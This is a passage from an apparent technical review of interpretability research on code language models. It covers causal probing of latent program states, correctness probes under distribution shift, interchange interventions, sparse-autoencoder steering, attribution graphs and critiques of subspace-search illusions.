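In *Latent Causal Probing*, Jin and Rinard introduced a separate technique. As Jin (2024) explains in a doctoral thesis, its purpose is to study whether language models can access the unobserved concepts that underlie their training text. It puts the generation of the data and the steps of the probing experiment into one structural causal model. Researchers can then intervene on how the data are generated and trace the effect through the model's hidden states. In the robot language, the data part has three kinds of variables:

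- Exogenous variables have no causes inside the graph. Here they are the random draws that determine the program and the starting grids.
- Latent variables are the robot states after each instruction, which the generator computes but leaves out of the text.
- Observed variables are the tokens of the starting grids, the final grids and the program.

If aᵢ is the i-th instruction and sᵢ the state after it, the generator computes

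sᵢ = exec(aᵢ, sᵢ₋₁)

where exec carries out one instruction. For a program of n instructions, the text contains s₀, sₙ and a₁ to aₙ. The states s₁ to sₙ₋₁ stay latent.

In this graph, the meanings of the instructions can affect a probe's score by two routes. They shape the training text and, through it, the model's hidden states. They also determine the labels on which the probe trains. Causal mediation analysis separates such routes by changing one and holding the other fixed. Writing S(labels, model) for the probe's score, the effect that passes through the model is

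S(original labels, model of original data) − S(original labels, model of altered data)

The earlier experiment kept the same model and compared original labels with altered ones, so the difficulty of the labels mattered. Here the labels stay fixed, so both probes face the same task, and the model trained on altered data provides the baseline. This baseline is valid only if that model's hidden states preserve the instructions as well as the original model's do, since otherwise its probe would have less information to interpret.

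If the model trained on the original data gives the higher score under these conditions, harder labels can't be the reason. That would be better evidence than the drops in the earlier experiment that the model, and not just the probe, had learned something about the robot's states. Jin concludes from grid-world experiments with the two techniques that language models can learn the unobserved variables behind their training data.

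The do_code study had to rely on judgement for its graph, including whether code length affects the presence of bugs. In the robot language, a line of the generator's code defines the arrow from an instruction to the next state, and no unrecorded habit of a programmer can influence both the instruction and the state. Ellie Pavlick, a computer scientist at Brown University who was not involved, told MIT News that the meaning of code, unlike that of natural language, "can be directly observed and manipulated".

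But researchers know only the data part of the graph from the generator, which contains nothing about how the model processes the text. They also still have to choose the altered meanings, and a poor choice can invalidate the comparison even when every arrow in the graph is correct.

### Whether the model uses the states

Neither study shows that the model uses the robot's state when it writes the next instruction. Rinard told MIT News that the results are consistent with the model doing so, but that the experiments "are not designed to answer this next question". Researchers could test this with an intervention that changes the robot's direction in the model's hidden state, then check whether the next instruction changes to match.

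Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, took this step with a different toy language. Each program has 16 assignments, such as `k=2`, `j=k` and `w=j`, and a last line naming the variable whose value the model must give. To find that value, the model has to follow a chain of up to four assignments and ignore the others. They trained a transformer with 37.8 million parameters on 450,000 programs.

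At first the model guessed numbers and was right about 12% of the time. Accuracy then jumped to 56%, because the model had learned to answer with a number from the first or second line. The researchers knew how the data was generated, so they could explain why this shortcut worked so well. Their sampling method favoured long chains, which tend to start near the top. Much later in training, accuracy rose above 99.9%.

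To see how the final model got its answers, Wu and colleagues changed the number at the start of the chain, for example from 8 to another digit. They then copied hidden states from the model's run on the changed program into its run on the original. Copying the state at the right token and layer made the model output the new number. The tokens and layers where this worked moved along the chain from one assignment to the next. This is direct evidence that the model uses the values it tracks.

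However, the model still used the shortcut. When the answer to a longer chain was in line 1, it often sent the number to the end of the program at an early layer, without following the assignments. Near-perfect accuracy on unseen programs therefore did not mean that the model always used the general method.

Models can also track the same state in different ways. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) studied models that track a series of rearrangements of three objects, which can end in any of six orders. Some models first compute whether the overall rearrangement is even or odd, which leaves three possible orders. Probes at around the second layer of these models gave the correct order a probability of about one third. A probe at the last layer alone would not reveal this intermediate step.

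### How far this carries to real code

The robot experiments show at most that predicting text can lead a model to represent states it has never seen, not that a model trained on ordinary code has done so. Jin acknowledges that the language was very simple and the model relatively small. The training task was also unusually favourable, because every program came with five worked examples of its effect, whereas most code in a repository has none.

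Independent replication is limited too. *Future Token Prediction* (2024) trained small models on a million programs for a version of the same task and scored the programs those models generated. No one outside the original group seems to have repeated the experiments with altered meanings.

Two later studies instead changed the rules for the model itself. *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (2025) tested large models on predicting the final state of programs in C\*, a small language that resembles C. *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (2026) describes prompts that give the model formal rules in which the keywords are swapped or disguised. A model that follows the rules should adapt, while one that relies on its training should answer as if the keywords had their usual meanings.

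The 2025 study found that models rely on those usual meanings. This result is compatible with a good representation of ordinary program states, since a model can rely on the usual meanings only if it has learned them. Gemini 2.5 Pro even predicted the final state of one randomly generated 492-line program.

Probes for program states in real code can rely on surface cues that the robot language excluded. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, ran solutions to standard Python exercises, recorded the final values of variables and trained probes on four code models to predict them. The right value often appears in the prompt, and guessing among the values there is right about 31% of the time. In three of the four models, the probes scored only 0.9 to 1.2 times that rate, although they scored 2.8 to 3.7 times the rate of random guessing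 among ten possible values.

In another of their tests, a text describes what is in several boxes and then changes the contents. Probes recovered the original contents with 54–87% accuracy and the updated contents with 0–29%, so they mostly detected what the text had stated rather than the result of the changes.

The result was better when the answer did not appear in the prompt. Ravulapalli and Chadha had six models follow a variable's value through Python programs and examined the cases the models got wrong. Probes recovered the right value at 5.8 to 9.3 times the rate of guessing among the candidates. The probe did not beat the model's own scores for the possible answers in any of the six models, so the information was not confined to the hidden states. The exercise results are also weaker evidence against models representing program states than they may seem, because they concern cases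 where the models had failed, and a model may well represent the state when it answers correctly.

Coding agents are an even harder case because the program keeps changing as they edit it and run its tests. In *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026) trained linear probes on two agents working in real repositories. The probes reached an AUROC of up to 0.83 when predicting whether the current code passed its tests, and they beat chance at predicting the results of edits up to about 25 steps ahead. The score fell to 0.50 with shuffled labels, which rules out a probe that only memorises. But an agent also reads the output of the tests it runs, and some tasks are easier than others, so a probe could use either cue without relying on any representation of what the program does.

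## Correctness signals: probes and causally located features on new data

A program is correct if it does what the task requires, and people usually check this by running tests. Reading a signal inside the model would take less work. In *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues (2025) reported that hidden states contain such a signal. They paired a correct and an incorrect program for each task, subtracted one hidden state from the other, and found the main direction along which these differences vary. This direction identified correct programs better than either the probability the model assigned to the code or the confidence it expressed when asked.

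The correct program in each pair was the benchmark's reference solution, and the incorrect one was a language model's failed attempt. One task is to add up the odd numbers at even positions in a list. The reference solution is a single line. The model's attempt uses a loop and a variable called `sum_of_odd_elements`, and it checks the odd positions by mistake. A direction that separates the two programs could reflect correctness, length or the author's style.

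Problem difficulty is another rival explanation whenever a study pools programs from many problems. Most solutions to easy problems are correct, so a probe can score well by detecting which problems are easy. The problem is a confounder in the strict sense because it influences both the hidden state and the chance that the program passes its tests.

### What new data can reveal

Held-out programs from the same dataset usually have the same accidental correlations as the training programs. In a new dataset, these correlations may disappear or reverse. If reference solutions are short in one dataset, a probe can learn to label short programs as correct. It will then fail on a dataset where many short programs are unfinished attempts. Researchers therefore test probes under distribution shift, meaning on data that differ systematically from the training data.

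A probe that relies on task difficulty may still predict correctness on new data, because difficulty predicts failure in almost any dataset. A probe that does read correctness may fail on new data if the model stores correctness differently for another language or kind of task.

Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, found that the model's own judgement of its answer is a further cue in mathematics and factual recall. Probes trained on correctness often ranked incorrect answers that the model judged correct above correct answers that it judged incorrect. Lu concludes that transfer to new data does not by itself show that a probe detects correctness.

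For code, *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues, 2026) changed the pairs used to find the direction, then used the direction to pick the correct program out of four. The table gives the accuracy in per cent, averaged over four models and several ways of reading the hidden states.

| Pairs used to find the direction | Tested on BigCodeBench | Tested on HumanEval |
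|---|---|---|
| Same benchmark | 56.7 | 52.8 |
| MBPP+, another benchmark | 35.2 | 44.4 |
| Tasks written by a language model | 21.5 | 42.6 |
| Same benchmark, reference solution and a copy with one bug | 19.6 | 47.6 |
| *Random guessing* | *25.0* | *25.0* |

The pairs in the fourth row differ only in the bug, so author style can't separate them. They gave a worse direction, but should have given a better one if style had only been adding noise. The direction still reached 83.3% on held-out BigCodeBench pairs of the same kind. Choosing the layer on the benchmark itself raised the 19.6% to 32.9%, still far below 56.7%.

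Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that telling a program from a damaged copy is a different task from judging independent attempts. The damaged copies also have their own cues. The most common edit on BigCodeBench, at about 31%, deleted a statement, which shortens the program and can leave a variable undefined. The 56.7% may partly reflect author style, if the four options also included a reference solution alongside models' attempts.

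### Swapping part of a hidden state between two programs

One proposed remedy is to use only the part of the hidden state that influences the model's answer. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* that features a model uses to solve a task should remain informative on new data, whereas features that only correlate with success may not. A method based on the features the model uses gave the best predictions on 8 of 10 natural-language tests under distribution shift.

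Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) tested this idea on code in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, using two open-weight models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b. Each model wrote ten solutions per problem and then judged whether each of its own solutions was correct, answering only "Yes" or "No". Because one model wrote all the programs in each comparison, author identity could not serve as a cue.

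To find the part of the hidden state that controls this verdict, they used distributed alignment search (DAS):

1. Take two programs that the model judges correctly, a base and a source.
2. Run the model on both, and record the hidden state at the last token before the verdict.
3. Within a small subspace, replace the base's hidden state with the source's. Leave the rest unchanged.
4. Let the base run continue, and check whether the model now gives the source's verdict.
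5. Adjust the subspace to make this happen more often, and repeat with other pairs.
6. On held-out pairs, measure how often the swap produces the source's verdict. This share is the interchange intervention accuracy.

The swap in step 3 is

h_new = h_base + RRᵀ(h_source − h_base)

where the columns of R are perpendicular directions of length 1. Campos and colleagues used six. As a small example, suppose a hidden state has three numbers and the subspace is the first of them. With a base of (2, 0, 5) and a source of (−4, 1, 3), the new state is (−4, 0, 5). If the source's verdict was "No" and the base's was "Yes", the model should now answer "No" about the base program.

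Campos and colleagues then used the subspace in two ways. A *value probe* is a linear classifier that receives only the six coordinates. *Counterfactual simulation* copies a program's coordinates into 16 other runs and measures how consistently those runs then produce that program's verdict. In both cases, a clear result suggests that the model is confident in its verdict and that the verdict is therefore more likely to be right.

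DAS finds what controls the model's verdict, but the model might base that verdict on a surface cue. If it tends to accept solutions to problems that look easy, then swapping its representation of difficulty will switch the verdict. The base and source usually came from different problems, so the training does not prevent DAS from finding difficulty instead of correctness. The training set also included only programs that the model classified correctly, so verdict and correctness always agreed and the swaps could not separate them. Training on pairs of similar length from the same problem would remove at least difficulty and length as confounds.

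### Results on a new language and a new benchmark

For the language shift, Campos and colleagues trained each predictor on solutions in one of Python, C++ and Java and tested it on another, using different problems from the same collection. For the benchmark shift, they trained on one benchmark and tested on the other, using LiveCodeBench (LCB), a set of algorithmic puzzles, and BigCodeBench (BCB), a set of practical tasks that use software libraries. The table shows each method's AUROC for predicting whether the model's verdict was right, where 0.5 is random guessing.

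| Model | Method | Same language | New language | LCB to BCB | BCB to LCB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | Probability of the verdict | 0.644 | 0.643 | 0.552 | 0.669 |
| | Probe on the full hidden state | 0.761 | 0.668 | 0.480 | 0.516 |
| | Counterfactual simulation | 0.759 | 0.728 | 0.453 | 0.680 |
| | Value probe | 0.758 | 0.728 | 0.485 | 0.695 |
| gpt-oss | Probability of the verdict | 0.542 | 0.536 | 0.598 | 0.544 |
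| | Probe on the full hidden state | 0.774 | 0.668 | 0.478 | 0.476 |
| | Counterfactual simulation | 0.808 | 0.691 | 0.572 | 0.556 |
| | Value probe | 0.713 | 0.646 | 0.599 | 0.605 |

The causally located features helped in one of these settings. For Qwen3-Coder on a new language, the value probe beat the best method without interventions by 0.042 on average (95% interval ±0.021) and was ahead on all three ways of dividing the problems. For gpt-oss on a new language, neither causal method was significantly ahead. No method transferred reliably between benchmarks, and all three trained methods for Qwen3-Coder did worse than random guessing when moved from LCB to BCB.

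Even the gain for Qwen3-Coder came mainly from recognising problems. An invented case shows how this can happen. Suppose a model solves an easy problem in nine of ten attempts and a hard problem in one of ten. A predictor gives every attempt at the easy problem the same high score and every attempt at the hard one the same low score. There are 10 × 10 = 100 ways to pair a correct program with an incorrect one:

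| Correct program from | Incorrect program from | Pairs | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| easy problem | hard problem | 81 | 81 |
| easy problem | easy problem | 9 | 4.5 (ties) |
| hard problem | hard problem | 9 | 4.5 (ties) |
| hard problem | easy problem | 1 | 0 |

The AUROC is 0.90, although the predictor knows nothing about individual programs. Comparing only attempts at the same problem gives 0.50.

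Campos and colleagues also reported this within-problem score. For Qwen3-Coder on a new language, it was between 0.616 and 0.618 for the ordinary probe and both causal methods. The causal methods' lead therefore came from identifying problems on which the model's judgments are often wrong, so the interventions had not removed the problem as a confounder. At best, the causal methods found a version of that signal that transfers better between languages.

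### A probe that works before the code exists

The causal methods were no better at predicting whether the program itself was correct. On a new language, the value probe scored 0.810 for Qwen3-Coder, slightly below the best method without interventions for each pair of languages. For gpt-oss, it scored significantly lower than that best method, by 0.068.

Campos and colleagues also trained ordinary probes on hidden states from three moments. The table gives the probes' AUROCs for predicting program correctness when they were trained and tested on the same language.

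| Hidden state | Qwen3-Coder, all programs | Qwen3-Coder, same problem | gpt-oss, all programs | gpt-oss, same problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before writing any code | 0.891 | 0.514 | 0.720 | 0.524 |
| At the end of the code | 0.895 | 0.620 | 0.864 | 0.781 |
| When judging the program | 0.886 | 0.553 | 0.851 | 0.772 |

For Qwen3-Coder, a probe scores about 0.89 both before and after the model writes a program. The probe is therefore almost entirely predicting which problems the model will solve. This helps decide which problems need testing, but not which of two solutions to the same problem to choose.

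The hidden states of gpt-oss contain information about individual programs, since the same-problem score reaches 0.78. The score falls to about 0.62 on a new language, which is consistent with much of it coming from language-specific cues. Length could be one such cue, because failed attempts may be systematically longer or shorter than successful ones, and Campos and colleagues report no adjustment for length.

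Program correctness also transferred between benchmarks much better than verdict correctness did. Methods trained on LCB and tested on BCB scored 0.58–0.66, about as well as those trained on BCB. Campos and colleagues attribute this transfer largely to difficulty. A confounder can therefore persist across a distribution shift and make a probe look robust.

### Features that predict errors and features that steer

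Tahimic and Cheng (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, searched sparse autoencoder features for signals of code correctness. They used Gemma 2 2B and 1,000 short Python problems, and read the hidden state at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any code.

The features that best predicted success or failure were different from those chosen for steering, partly because Tahimic and Cheng chose the predictors by how strongly they were active and the steering features by how often they were active. They don't report steering with the predictors.

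They describe the prediction of errors as reliable because the best feature had an F-score of 0.821. But the model solved only 29.9% of the problems. Always predicting failure would have a precision of 0.701 and a recall of 1, which gives

F-score = 2 × 0.701 × 1 / (0.701 + 1) = 0.82

The feature therefore does no better on this measure than a rule that ignores the model. Its AUROC of about 0.6 is a weak signal. Because no code existed yet, the signal can only reflect the problem and how the model is likely to handle it, so difficulty is the obvious explanation. The study does not control for difficulty or length.

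Steering towards correct code repaired 4.04% of the failed programs and broke 14.66% of the successful ones. At the model's usual success rate, that is about 28 repairs and 44 new failures per 1,000 problems. Removing the steering direction from the model's weights broke 83.6% of the successful programs, compared with 19.0% for a control feature. However, after the removal the model often wrote only comments or nothing. The direction therefore seems necessary for writing code, a much broader function than making code correct.

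### Predicting errors from attribution graphs

He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *CodeCircuit*, predicted whether each line of a program was correct from the structure of the model's computation. They used the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 2B. An attribution graph breaks down one prediction into contributions from parts of the model. To build it, the researchers replace each MLP layer with a transcoder, a network that imitates the layer using a few active features. They hold the attention patterns fixed, so that each feature's direct influence on a later one is a simple product:

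edge weight = activation of the earlier feature × its effect on the later feature per unit of activation

The graph's nodes are the features, the input tokens, the possible outputs and error terms for what the transcoders fail to reproduce. After removing nodes with little influence, He and colleagues summarised each graph as numbers, such as its node and edge counts, its density and the model's uncertainty about the next token. A classifier based on decision trees predicted from these numbers whether the line was correct.

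| Tested on | Trained on the same language | Trained on another language | Highest token probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 0.80 | 0.53–0.55 | 0.51 |
| Java | 0.68 | 0.59–0.62 | 0.56 |
| C++ | 0.72 | 0.57–0.59 | 0.54 |

Most of the advantage over token probability disappears on a new language, particularly for Python, though He and colleagues take the results across languages as evidence of universal signs of error.

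A line's position could explain part of the success within a language. GPT-4o labeled the lines and was instructed to mark every line after the first logical error as incorrect, so later lines are labeled incorrect more often. Later lines also follow more text, which tends to give the model more active features, and the classifier received the number of active features. He and colleagues found that the AUROC in Python rose from about 0.80 to nearly 0.92 as programs grew from 10 to 30 lines. They attribute this to richer internal activity, but a classifier that relied on position might improve in the same way. They compared results at different lengths without adjusting for length, position or difficulty. A baseline that received only the line number would be easy to add.

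They also describe an intervention on a binary search in which the model had written `high = mid`, which can cause an endless loop. Suppressing one feature made it write the correct `high = mid - 1`. This shows that the feature affected that line, but it is a single example with no comparison to other features, so it doesn't show that the graphs identify the causes of errors in general.

### Can a search find a subspace that the model does not normally use?

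DAS tries many subspaces and keeps one that changes the output. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, by Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2023), shows that such a subspace can work through a pathway that is normally inactive. Their example is a network with three hidden units. For an input x, the units can be written as

h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x, output = 2h₂ + h₃

The output depends on x only through h₃. The first unit varies with x but is not connected to the output, while the second is connected but never varies.

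With x = 1 as the base and x = 3 as the source, swapping the direction that gives equal weight to h₁ and h₂ changes the base state from (1, 0, 1) to (2, 1, 1) and the output from 1 to 3. Swapping h₃ has the same effect on the output. An interchange test would therefore accept a direction that the network never uses to compute its answer.

Makelov and colleagues propose splitting the direction into a part that can affect the output and a part that cannot, then swapping only the first. In the example, this leaves h₂, which is zero in both runs, so the effect vanishes, which reveals the problem. An effect that remains is evidence of a real pathway. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under Makelov and colleagues' definition. They attribute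 the illusions observed in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated the subspaces.

More flexible searches carry a greater risk. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, unrestricted non-linear maps can match any network to any algorithm. In an experiment on identifying which person a sentence refers to, their maps reached 100% interchange accuracy on language models with random weights. The proof doesn't cover linear subspaces like the one Campos and colleagues used, but the experiment suggests repeating the search on an untrained model as a simple control.

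Linear searches can also exaggerate an effect. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) compared copying learned subspaces with copying the entire hidden state, which requires no search. In a small Qwen model processing film reviews, copying one learned direction just before the output changed the answer three times as much as copying everything. To a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole, so the rest of the state must have shifted the answer in the opposite direction by about twice the effect of copying everything.

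Most of this excess came from the training objective, which rewarded ever larger effects. It largely disappeared when Tanyel and Ayvaz trained the direction to match the effect of copying the whole state. The usual objective even found directions that had an effect at places inside the models where copying the whole state had no significant effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend reporting the whole-state result beside the result for every learned direction.

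Campos and colleagues acknowledge the objection and compare their learned subspaces with random ones of the same size. For Qwen3-Coder on a new language, value probes scored 0.70–0.75 on the learned subspace and 0.48–0.61 on random ones, so the search did find a subspace with information about the verdict's reliability. These scores do not show whether the model normally uses that subspace, and the paper reports neither a whole-state swap nor the checks proposed by Makelov and colleagues.

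The gpt-oss results show that a subspace can control a verdict without predicting whether the verdict is reliable. At layers 17 to 21, swaps produced the intended verdict 91–95% of the time, but value probes on the same subspaces scored only 0.52–0.58 on a new language, no better than on random subspaces. At layers 11 and 13, swaps worked only 54–64% of the time, but the probes did better, at 0.56–0.68. This is probably because the later subspaces contain little more than the coming answer, so copying "Yes" from one run to another changes the verdict whether or not the program is correct.
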